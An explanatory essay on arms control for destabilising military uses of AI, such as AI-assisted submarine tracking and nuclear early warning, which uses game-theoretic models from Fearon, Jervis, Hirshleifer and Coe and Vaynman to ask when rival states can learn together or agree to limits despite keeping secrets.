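# Limiting Destabilising Military Uses of AI While States Keep Their Secrets

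## Why rivals might limit military AI, and why they hide it

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that learns patterns from data, for tasks ranging from sorting satellite images to steering drones. Some of these uses may make war between nuclear-armed states more likely. Rival governments would all gain from knowing which ones, and perhaps from agreeing to limit them, but each has good reasons to hide what it has built. The search for missile submarines is a clear example of this conflict.

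A ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) carries nuclear missiles and hides while on patrol. According to Sanchez's *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, planners have long thought these submarines safe from a surprise attack because they give off weak signals and can threaten their targets from a very large area of sea. A state that owns them can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, which is called a second-strike capability. Nuclear deterrence depends on this capability. Under the doctrine, as described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), if each side's weapons can survive the other's first strike, the near-certainty of devastating retaliation deters both sides from attacking.

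Several states are trying to make submarines easier to find. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US government commission, Horowitz (2026) describes a Chinese plan called "Transparent Ocean". It has five layers: seabed sensors joined by cable, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software to combine their data into one picture. The system is still being researched and prototyped, and Horowitz doubts that AI will ever make the ocean truly transparent, because communication under water is difficult. He adds that the American military wants to do the same with AI. The UK Government's *UK unveils new undersea warfare technology to counter threat from Russia* announced a British programme, Atlantic Bastion, in December 2025. It will link ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels through AI-powered acoustic detection. According to UK Defence Journal's *UK developing AI-enabled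 sonar systems to monitor Atlantic*, Britain, the United States and Australia are also working together on an algorithm for the processing systems of maritime patrol aircraft.

A network that can track attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, may well detect missile submarines too, and states that have missile submarines must plan for that. This applies even though the British government presents Atlantic Bastion as a way to protect cables and pipelines, and Horowitz worries mostly about American attack submarines.

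A state that gets such a network to work will want to keep it secret. An opponent who learned of it could make its submarines quieter, turn to electronic warfare, or attack the network before it was complete. *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines*, a trade-press report from Army Recognition, lists all three responses. But secrecy does not remove the danger, because the opponent will hear rumours. If it comes to doubt that its submarines would survive an attack, it has a reason to fire at the network's owner early in a crisis, while it still can.

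This danger depends on what governments believe the technology can do as much as on what it can actually do. Asia Times reports that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, found Chinese articles claiming that such a system could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. The analysts cautioned that this would take many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on the target vessels. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, judges a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. If he is right, a government that believed the 5 per cent figure would needlessly expose itself and its rival to terrible risks. The two sides largely share the uncertainty about how far the technology can ever go, but each has private information about how well its own system works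 today.

### The basic terms

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first or feels pressed to do so in a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that rivals in this condition may still fight, but only if one of them deliberately chooses war. A destabilising use of AI is a military use that raises the chance of war or escalation, whatever advantage it gives its owner. For example, a submarine-tracking network could be destabilising even if it were an excellent military investment.

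Arms control is the usual name for attempts to deal with such weapons by agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it broadly as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons, or of particular weapon features and applications. The agreement may be a binding treaty, a political declaration or an unwritten restraint, but most of the time states manage none of these and compete instead.

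Some agreements contain a capability limit, a rule on what a state may build or possess. For example, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each for shooting down incoming missiles. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers at each. Other agreements contain a conduct rule, which governs what a state may do with what it has. The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons is an example. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, want to build US–Chinese restraint from such rules because China refuses to begin with verifiable limits on its nuclear forces. They concede that whoever decides which behaviour counts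 as responsible may do so in their own interests.

Conduct rules suit AI in one respect, since they do not require anyone to count it. But they are also easier to abandon, because states still have the weapon. CNAS notes that early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing did not last once armed forces found them impractical to obey in war.

Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and exchanges of doctrine, require less of states than either kind of rule. They reduce misreading without limiting weapons. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) argues for such measures on the grounds that all countries have an interest in preventing unintended war. Its Cold War precedents include the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Washington and Moscow concluded to avoid miscalculation between their navies.

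Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The least troublesome method uses national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection, and work without entering the other's territory. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the phrase appeared in the US–Soviet agreements of 1972, when both parties agreed to check compliance with their own assets and without on-site inspection. According to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative), the ABM Treaty also forbade each party to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately conceal things from them.

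Monitoring that proves a state is complying with an arms control treaty may also reveal facts that help the monitor in a conflict. Coe and the political scientist Jane Vaynman trace the rarity of arms control mainly to this transparency–security trade-off. Satellites photograph military bases whether or not a treaty exists, so a treaty that relies on them gives away nothing new, but inspections can. Vaynman, in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), imagines an inspector who has come to look at a battleship. The host has to worry about everything else the inspector might see at the naval base, and even about the dust on their shoes. This worry is reasonable, since US and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, which both governments quietly tolerated.

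### The uses in dispute

The debate over stability focuses mainly on five military uses of AI. Horowitz warns that evidence can't yet settle it, at least for nuclear systems, because armed forces have barely begun to use AI in them.

Tracking nuclear forces includes searching for submarines and for mobile missiles on land, where drones and data-fusing software would follow the vehicles that carry them. A state that expects to lose its missiles to a first strike has a reason to launch them early.

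Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, people, communications and procedures through which a state orders, uses or withholds nuclear weapons. AI could be added to it as software that recognises a missile launch sooner than a person would. The danger is that the software raises a false alarm, and the officers on watch believe it or do not see it in time. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system, which used no machine learning, falsely reported an American attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm a malfunction and reported it as one. A machine-learning system would have a further handicap, because it would have to train on simulated attacks in the absence of real ones.

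Decision-support software sifts intelligence and proposes options to commanders. It could be destabilising if it sped up conventional war so much that leaders feared losing before they could think. That fear would tempt them to adopt launch on warning (firing before the incoming weapons land) or to give subordinates advance authority to fire. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares the result to "flash crashes" in financial markets, where automated trades move prices faster than people can react. Rival states have no authority above them that can call a halt, as regulators can in a market.

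Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human order. CNAS gives the example of a crew near a disputed border told to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," an instruction that humans can follow and machines cannot. A weapon that keeps following its programming after circumstances have changed could turn a skirmish into a larger conflict.

In AI-run cyber operations, software finds and exploits weaknesses in an opponent's networks. *Eye to eye in AI* (Nurkin and Konaev, 2022) lists strategic cyberattacks among the capabilities AI could provide. An intrusion into nuclear warning networks could cause a false alarm or look to the victim like preparation for a first strike.

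There are serious counterarguments. Horowitz observes that many of these scenarios require armed forces to behave foolishly. Militaries want systems that work, and leaders dislike giving up the choice of whether to escalate. In 2022, the United States declared that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. CNAS acknowledges that AI could even help by improving intelligence analysis, which could make military strength easier to judge and so lead to fewer wars that begin from miscalculation.

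Horowitz thinks that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems. If he is right, the five uses are connected. A rival's progress in tracking submarines could frighten a government into automating its own early warning, and the most frightened governments would find it hardest to honour a promise to keep humans in control.

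### Why states keep quiet

Surprise is the most obvious reason for secrecy. A weapon is more effective if the enemy has not prepared for it, and a state that believes it is ahead has the most to lose by giving warning. Daley (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *Proving the Negative*, arguing that if a large lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the state that is behind may welcome mutual monitoring, but the leader has no incentive to join.

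Preventing countermeasures is a separate reason for secrecy, because it still applies once the surprise is gone. Everyone may know that a detection network exists while its owner still hides which sounds it picks out and where it can't detect them. This reason is stronger for learning systems. Nurkin and Konaev note that small changes to a system's data or algorithms can make it malfunction or reach wrong conclusions, so a rival who understood the software in detail might learn how to fool it.

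States also hide weakness. Horowitz calls ambiguity "a strategic asset" under the sea, since an opponent who is unsure where a vessel is, what it carries or what it is for will tend to be cautious. Ambiguity is presumably most useful to a navy whose equipment is worse than outsiders think. An accurate inspection would reveal that weakness and make opponents less cautious, even if the navy had broken no rule.

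States also keep secrets to protect their intelligence sources. A government that accuses a rival of cheating may have to show how it found out. Vaynman cites work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who found that states hesitate to reveal violations they have detected when doing so would expose their intelligence capabilities. This secrecy weakens an agreement because the honest party may see a breach and say nothing.

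Commercial secrets matter more for AI than they did for missiles, because private firms build so much of it. Daley describes what a monitor might request to confirm that a company had trained its model within an agreed limit: an inventory of its chips, how they are connected, how heavily they are used, the network traffic, and details of the training itself. Those records would also show how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process. Companies might therefore refuse such monitoring even if their government were willing to expose its own secrets.

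### Why AI is hard to observe

Because AI is software, an update can change what a drone or sonar system does without changing how it looks from above. Metis Institute's *Conventional arms control and emerging technologies* calls the verifiability of limits on countable hardware a key element of successful arms control, and several new technologies, including autonomy in weapons, do not fit that pattern. Outsiders end up studying paperwork such as contracts. Nurkin and Konaev report an estimate that China's military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment, which researchers at Georgetown University derived from 343 contracts in 2021. Outsiders can learn little from such a figure about whether any of the equipment works.

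The technology is also largely civilian in origin. According to Daley, the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An observer can learn most of what matters about a missile silo by seeing it, because it has only one purpose, but cannot do the same with a data centre.

Rapid change makes matters worse, because a limit can go out of date while it is in force. Suppose two states agree to declare every training run above a certain amount of computation. Better algorithms may then produce the worrying capability with too little computation to require a declaration. Newer models can also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare. A rival may also cross a threshold without leaving a clear physical sign. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of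 the Atomic Screw* contrasts advanced AI with the early nuclear age, when paper air filters supplied physical evidence, and predicts no equivalent for AI.

Daley points out, however, that training a leading model leaves traces because it takes thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of power and cooling, and a concentrated supply chain. These traces help in detecting the largest general-purpose models, but probably help less with a specialised program that sorts sonar signals, which may need far less computing. For that kind of program, the hardware around it, such as cables, buoys, patrol vessels and satellites, may be better evidence. Even finding all of this hardware would not reveal how well the network tracked submarines.

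No method of checking compliance will make rivals want restraint if they don't already. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that, in arms control generally, both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can seriously work out how to enforce it. Rivals who might be open to limits on military AI must then work out what they can usefully learn together about its dangers while each keeps secrets, and what an agreement needs in order to work without exposing those secrets.

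## Theory of what rivals gain by learning together and lose by revealing

In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which gave arms control its usual definition. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes the central passage, which describes the military relation between potential enemies as "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

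If they are right, military competition is not a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Rivals in a zero-sum game could never both gain by learning the same fact, because any fact that helped one would hurt the other. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal *Operations Research*, treats even war as non-zero-sum, but concedes that this relation between enemies is "still only dimly understood". Identifying which facts could help both sides requires separating what one side knows and hides from what neither side knows.

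### How hidden facts can lead to war

The standard account of hidden facts comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) begins with the puzzle of why states fight, given that war is costly and so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer. In his example, two states dispute $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, and any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two states c(A) and c(B) as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c(A) and p + c(B), which Fearon calls the bargaining range.

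Private information can hide the range of bargains that both states would prefer to war. If each state is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. But Fearon thinks ignorance alone can't explain a war, because two rational governments with different estimates should each suspect that the other knows something it doesn't. By sharing what they know, they could reach a common estimate and find the bargain. An explanation of war therefore also needs a reason why they don't share it.

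His answer is that states have incentives to misrepresent what they know. A state wants to avoid war, but it gets a better deal by seeming stronger or more willing to fight than it is. Its rival knows this, so in Fearon's model, when a state loses and risks nothing by talking, the rival makes the same demand whatever it hears. A signal is informative only if it involves a loss or risk that a weaker or less determined state would not want to accept, as mobilising troops does, and such signals can themselves bring war closer. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected bluster from St Petersburg, and the warning had little effect on them.

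States also hide strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about its opponent, and its leaders knew how far their own army had improved. If the Russians had understood this, they might have made concessions that Japan would have accepted. But they had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and Japan would have hurt its chances of winning by explaining how it planned to win. A navy with a working submarine-tracking network is in much the same position, because the evidence that would convince an opponent would also help the opponent's submarines escape detection.

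Fearon admits that theorists had not yet fully worked out this argument about concealment. A later reply, *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts that his conditions are necessary for war but not that they are sufficient, and compares explaining any particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. On that view, private information makes war possible, but nobody can use it to predict which disputes will end in war.

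### Why shared uncertainty is different

Fearon's argument requires at least one state to know something the other doesn't. At present, neither side knows whether decision-support software on both sides would turn a border clash into a general war, so neither can hide the answer or lie about it, and no inspector could uncover it. Fearon also relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it. Two equally uninformed states should therefore estimate the same odds of escalation, which leaves the bargaining range intact.

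Much of the uncertainty about military AI seems to be of this kind. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior American security officials and experts for *AI and International Security* (2026), and found nobody who was confident of predicting the technology's effects. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. The researchers work at OpenAI and propose that AI laboratories supply the missing technical knowledge, which would give companies like theirs a larger role. But the people who reported the uncertainty came mostly from government, universities and national laboratories.

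The distinction between the two kinds of ignorance is not always clear. Fearon accepts that analysts with identical facts may reach different conclusions because the world is complicated. He sets this aside as a failure of full rationality, but such disagreement is likely to be common with a technology that has no record in war. A shared question may also depend partly on private information. For example, the best joint answer about submarine tracking would draw on each navy's secret results. The uncertainty also stops being shared once one side runs the decisive test alone.

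Secrets can keep two states from finding a bargain, whereas uncertainty they share may lead both to deploy something they would have left alone had they understood it.

### A game of learning together

A small game with illustrative numbers makes the benefit of learning precise. Two states each decide whether to field a new AI system. With probability 0.8 the system is harmless, and a state gains 3 by fielding it and 0 by holding back, whatever the other does. With probability 0.2 it is destabilising, and each state's payoff depends on both choices. The table gives two versions of the destabilising case.

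| Choices when the use is destabilising | Version 1: fielding alone hurts the fielder | Version 2: fielding alone pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One fields, the other holds back | fielder −4, rival −6 | fielder 5, rival −12 |
| Both field | −10 each | −10 each |

Suppose first that neither state in version 1 knows which case it is in. If the rival fields the system, fielding it too gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−10) = 0.4, while holding back gives 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. If the rival holds back, fielding gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−4) = 1.6, and holding back gives 0. Fielding is better whatever the rival does, so both states field it and each expects 0.4.

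Now suppose both states can learn from a reliable joint study whether the system is harmless or destabilising before they choose. If it is harmless, both field it and get 3. If it is destabilising, each state does better by holding back whatever the rival does. It gets 0 instead of −4 if the rival holds back, and −6 instead of −10 if the rival fields the system. Both therefore hold back and get 0. Before the study, each state's expected result is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, which is 2 higher than without it. The states need no treaty or inspectors to achieve this, and neither has to disclose anything about its own forces.

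A state that learned the answer alone would even want to share it. If it kept the answer secret, its rival would still field the system, so in the destabilising case the informed state would hold back and get −6. Its expected payoff would be 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, compared with 2.4 if it shared the answer. In the harmless case the informed state gets 3 whatever the rival does, so it gains nothing from a false warning and the rival can believe a warning it receives.

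That last feature is fragile because military advantages are usually worth more when nobody else has them. If being the only owner of a harmless system had a payoff of 5 instead of 3, the informed state would always warn of danger, so its rival would learn nothing from the warning, which is Fearon's problem again. Rivals therefore have a reason to choose research that both can check rather than an exchange of warnings.

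To be useful, a study also has to change somebody's decision. Hirshleifer (1971) writes in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that "Information is of value only if it can affect action." In version 1, a state fields the system as long as it puts the chance of danger below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If a study raises the estimate from 20 to 30 per cent, both states still field it, and each now expects 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−10) = −0.9. They have learned that their position is worse than they thought, but neither will stop unless the other is bound to stop too.

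### When knowledge is not enough

In version 2, a state that fields a destabilising system alone gains 5 and its rival loses 12. A submarine-tracking network might fit this version if it gave its owner great leverage over a rival that had none, but made war more likely if both had one.

Suppose both states learn that the system is destabilising. If the rival holds back, fielding the system yields 5 instead of 0. If the rival fields it, fielding yields −10 instead of −12. So both states field it, and each gets −10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by abandoning restraint whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Knowledge alone therefore does not change either state's expected payoff, which is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−10) = 0.4 with or without the study.

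In version 2, the two states need both the study and an enforceable limit. A limit that makes both hold back in the destabilising case raises the expected result to 2.4. If they banned the system outright before finding out what it does, each would get 0, which is worse than the 0.4 they get by fielding it blindly, because in four cases out of five they would be giving up a harmless system.

A limit is hard to enforce when no authority stands above the parties. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot. Nor can they rely on punishing a betrayal later, because the victim may not survive it. He calls this a commitment problem, and it can arise even when neither side has any secrets.

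The same reasoning explains how a weapon can be destabilising. If whoever attacks first in the $100 dispute wins 60 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $40 to either side ($60 minus the $20 cost of war), and any split that gives each side at least $40 still keeps the peace. If the attacker wins 80 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $60 to either side. No division of $100 can give both of them that much, so every settlement leaves at least one side tempted to strike. This happens whenever a state's chance of winning if it strikes first exceeds its chance if it is struck first by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the amount in dispute.

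Fearon doubts that this extreme case has been common, or that it explains even the outbreak of war in 1914. He finds it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range, which makes secrets and bluffs more likely to lead to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of his mechanisms to states racing towards AI more capable than any human, and argues that commitment problems are the greater danger. If that is right, joint study alone would do little about the most powerful systems, even if it helped with less capable ones.

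### Telling offence from defence

The two versions of the game differ only in their payoffs, and states can sometimes change them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis asked when states can co-operate despite the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself tend to make others less safe. Working from the prisoner's dilemma, he argued that co-operation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm, when exploiting others brings little gain, when mutual restraint brings large benefits, when mutual hostility does great harm, and when each side expects the other to co-operate.

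In version 2, then, a state could lower both the 5 its rival would gain and the 12 it would lose, for example by making its submarines quieter. If the figures moved all the way to those in version 1, shared knowledge would be enough without enforcement. If instead a state no longer gained by fielding alone but still lost 12 by being the only one to hold back, each would hold back if it expected the other to do so, and field otherwise. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Fearon thinks two states ought to be able to solve it by talking, and hotlines and exchanges of doctrine would be most useful here.

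Jervis also identified two features of military technology that make the security dilemma milder: an advantage for defence over offence, and a visible difference between defensive and offensive forces. The visible difference lets a state protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and lets negotiators restrict offensive weapons while leaving the rest alone. The situation is most dangerous when offence has the advantage and offensive and defensive forces look the same.

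Many military uses of AI do badly on the second feature, since a software update can switch an undersea network from guarding cables to following missile submarines. Nuclear deterrence also makes it harder to label systems as defensive or offensive, because a system that would protect a country's population from retaliation also weakens its opponent's second-strike capability. Governments could still create some visible differences by choosing where they put equipment, though this would reassure a rival only about the hardware it could see. Sensors clustered around a country's own cables are less alarming than sensors spread across a rival's patrol areas, even if the software is identical.

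### When learning destroys a deal

So far the two states have been interchangeable, so anything bad for one was equally bad for the other. Real technologies benefit some states and harm others, and a study might reveal which.

Hirshleifer imagines people who trade claims on next year's corn. Each has a 0.6 probability of having 200 units and a 0.4 probability of having only 80. Someone who secretly learns which it will be can sell the claims that are about to become worthless, which raises their expected utility (a score for how well off they expect to be) from 9.54 to 10.21. If everybody learns at once, prices adjust and the score stays at 9.54, because there is no more corn than before. Public knowledge helps the community only when people can use it to change what they produce.

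Public knowledge can also make people worse off by destroying their chance to share a risk, which economists call the "Hirshleifer effect". Two neighbours who each fear a fire may agree to split the cost of rebuilding. If they already know whose house will burn, the other neighbour has no reason to agree.

An arms limit can fail in the same way. Suppose that unrestricted competition in some use of AI would leave one state better off by 6 and the other worse off by 8, and that each is equally likely to win. Each expects (6 − 8) ÷ 2 = −1, so both would accept a limit that gives them 0. If a study then reveals the likely winner, that state refuses. The likely loser could still offer compensation, since avoiding a loss of 8 is worth more than the 6 the winner would give up. But the compensation would have to be worth at least 6, whereas before the study none was needed. Compensation between rivals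 usually means political concessions, which are hard to agree on. Perry World House describes how supporters of arms control already worry that if they look too eager, the other side will demand concessions in unrelated disputes.

Pruet and colleagues warn that a government that understands the strategic situation better may become confident enough of victory to start a conflict, or may find that others have learned the gaps in its defences. They suggest that uncertainty may have produced a period of "false stability", in which costly preparations look premature because nobody knows whether AI will matter. They therefore argue for doing the research quickly, while there is still time to adapt. A cautious government could instead conclude that it should not do the research.

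The best reply to the Hirshleifer effect is for rivals to agree on a rule before they commission the study, just as people buy fire insurance before a fire. Hirshleifer himself distinguishes information that arrives before people have committed themselves from information that arrives afterwards. Before the study, rivals might promise, for example, not to field any early-warning software that a joint panel finds prone to cascading false alarms, since neither would know yet whose software would be barred.

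This works only while the uncertainty is shared. A state that already believes it is ahead has little reason to sign, which is the difficulty Daley found with mutual monitoring. The rule must also hold once the result is known. In the example above, keeping the promise leaves the eventual winner 6 worse off, so it will be tempted to leave. An early agreement avoids the quarrel over terms but still needs enforcement, and Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model addresses what that enforcement would expose.

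Rivals can also choose questions whose answers don't show which of them is ahead, as a comparison of their sonar software would. For example, scientists could use invented systems to study whether two automated warning systems could set each other off, which is a danger to both sides. This won't always be possible, since a finding that submarine tracking works at all would hurt the state with noisier submarines more. Still, Cold War scientific exchanges about the effects of weapons offer some precedent.

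### When states reveal secrets anyway

States sometimes disclose military secrets by choice, because a weapon cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet announced it.

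In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Green and Long study clandestine capabilities, which the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. Revealing one invites countermeasures, but a rival cannot take a hidden one into account. Most earlier scholars concluded that states have few reasons to reveal these capabilities. Green and Long argue that long peacetime competitions are different, because a state may want political influence now more than surprise in a war that may never come. They find that states are more likely to disclose a capability when it could be duplicated and when the rival may be unable to counter it. The first condition makes sense because a state that can get the same result by other means loses less if its rival defeats one of them.

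Military AI often seems to fail the second condition, because a rival that understood the software might find a cheap way to fool it within weeks, whereas building quieter submarines takes decades. On Green and Long's reasoning, a navy might therefore advertise the reach of its sensors while hiding the algorithms that interpret them. Disclosure also creates a risk beyond the two rivals. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the risk that clandestine technologies will spread. Software is easier to copy than a submarine, and other states can learn where to invest just from the news that a method works.

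Voluntary disclosures are also a poor basis for a joint assessment, because governments choose them for their effect on rivals. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, treats the choice of what to reveal, and when, as a tool of long-term competition, and draws his cases from American bombers, the F-117 stealth aircraft and tests of missile interception. A state that follows this approach shows its rival the capabilities most likely to impress it. It would most want to hide the weaknesses that could cause an accidental war, such as warning software that mistakes unusual weather for missiles, but those are the weaknesses both sides would most need to understand.

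AI may change how long any of these secrets last. Pruet and colleagues ask whether it will soon be able to infer protected facts from unprotected ones, and note that it could do this inside a small data centre that outsiders cannot see into. A government that expected to lose a secret within a year would give up less by disclosing it in exchange for a limit, but it would also have a stronger reason to use its advantage first.

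## A bargaining model of when an arms limit can work

A state that admits inspectors in exchange for a limit gives up some secrets at once, and benefits only if the limit holds. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model of that choice. Their starting puzzle, which resembles Fearon's about war, is why states arm largely without agreed limits. Arming is expensive, and in 2016 the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces. Two states should therefore be able to agree on the settlement that arming would have produced and keep the money.

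Coe and Vaynman think the fear that a rival will cheat in secret only partly explains why arms control is so rare. A government can prove that a factory isn't making missiles by letting its rival look inside, though it can't easily prove how determined it is to fight. A full explanation must therefore include why governments so often refuse inspections.

### The players and their choices

Two states, A and B, divide a disputed prize worth 1 in every period, with no fixed end. B may arm, and A wants to know whether B is arming. For example, B could be a state whose navy might adapt its cable-protection sensors to track missile submarines, and A the state that owns the submarines.

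At the start of each period, A either offers B a share of the prize or takes a costly action that ends the bargaining. This action represents anything A might do alone to preserve its power, such as an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or a build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects it. Rejection also leads to costly conflict. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arming. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. A success strengthens B in all later bargaining, and everyone learns of it at once. After a failure, B can try again.

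At the start of the next period, A receives a signal. If B invested and failed, A finds out with probability τc when B is closed and τo when B is open. A can still watch a closed state with satellites, spies and intercepted communications. If B is open, A also has inspectors, overflights or reports from B. The signal can miss cheating, but it never gives a false alarm.

### What happens without a deal

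Without an agreement to limit arms, A offers B only the least that B would accept, which depends on how well B would do in a conflict. Arming raises that minimum, so B arms if it expects to gain more than arming costs. A anticipates this and may either tolerate the arming or act first, both to prevent the shift in power and to avoid the waste of B's repeated investments. Either way, the two states lose part of what they could have shared.

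The example below uses illustrative numbers. A payoff in the next period is worth 0.95 of the same payoff today, so a prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in total. A conflict destroys 2 of that 20. It leaves A with 12 and B with 6 if B is unarmed, and A with 8 and B with 10 if B is armed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth today of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.95 |
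| λ | Chance that one period's investment succeeds | 0.3 |
| k | Cost to B of one period's investment | 0.05 |
| τc | Chance per period that A detects a failed investment while B is closed | To be found |
| WnB | B's value from conflict once it is newly armed | 10 |
| VpB | B's value if A catches it and punishes it | 6 |
| S | Surplus: what a deal is worth to both states together, minus what they would get under punishment | 2 |

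B expects to gain 0.95 × 0.3 × (10 − 6) = 1.14 from an investment that costs 0.05, so it arms. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* gives a test for whether A will tolerate this. If A did, B could expect at least (−0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 10)/(1 − 0.95 × 0.7), or about 8.36, by trying until it succeeded. A would want at least the 12 it could get by acting now. These add up to about 20.36, but a peace in which B keeps paying to arm is worth only about 19.85 to the two states combined. A therefore acts, and A gets 12 and B gets 6.

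Even here, B stays closed to monitoring because openness would help A in the conflict. It is not trying to hide its intentions, since everyone expects it to arm.

### A limit checked from outside

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A gives it a larger share of the prize. If A detects cheating, both states return to the outcome without a deal. When B remains closed to monitoring, such a deal is possible if:

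δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(WnB − VpB)

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success multiplied by how much better B does armed than punished, minus the cost of the investment. The left-hand side is the surplus B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that cheating ends the deal. The deal ends if the investment succeeds (λ), or if it fails and A detects it (τc(1 − λ)). The factor δ appears on both sides because the gain from success and the loss of the surplus both arrive one period later.

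With these numbers, S = 20 − 12 − 6 = 2. The right-hand side is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 4 = 1.09. The left-hand side is 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7τc) × 2 = 0.57 + 1.33τc. A deal therefore needs a detection chance, τc, of at least 0.52/1.33, or about 0.39 per period.

Monitoring of this quality can deter B from cheating even though it would miss about half of all determined attempts. If B kept cheating, it would have about a 52 per cent chance of finishing arming before A caught it. B would get 10 if it finished and 6 if it were caught. After subtracting the cost of trying, that gamble is worth no more to B than the certain 8 that the deal can give it while leaving A the 12 it must keep.

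The required detection chance depends on how much the weapon would help B in a conflict and how fast B can build it. If arming raised B's conflict value to 12 instead of 10, the required chance would rise to 0.82. If B's chance of successfully arming in each period were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the required detection chance would rise to 0.95. If B's chance of success were above about 0.51, even certain detection would not be enough. Coe and Vaynman exclude that case by assuming that periods are short, so that A can react before much arming has happened. The assumption suits warships, which take years to build, better than a change that B can install as a software update.

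### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

Suppose A's own intelligence gives it only a 0.2 chance of detecting that B is arming. B would then have to open itself to monitoring. Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of openness would always support a deal if the inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, because B would lose nothing by being open.

Inspectors usually learn more than that. *The technology of verification*, Krass's chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the instruments of verification as exactly the same as those of intelligence gathering. Some exposure is unavoidable. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* gives the example of a rule that bans a weapon from military bases. To check compliance, a state must learn where the bases are, which also gives it a list of targets. Other exposure is incidental, such as what an inspector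 notices on the way to the right building, and better procedures can reduce it.

A deal with inspections must meet the earlier condition, with τo in place of τc and with punishments that reflect what A has learned. It must also meet a condition that protects B:

1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

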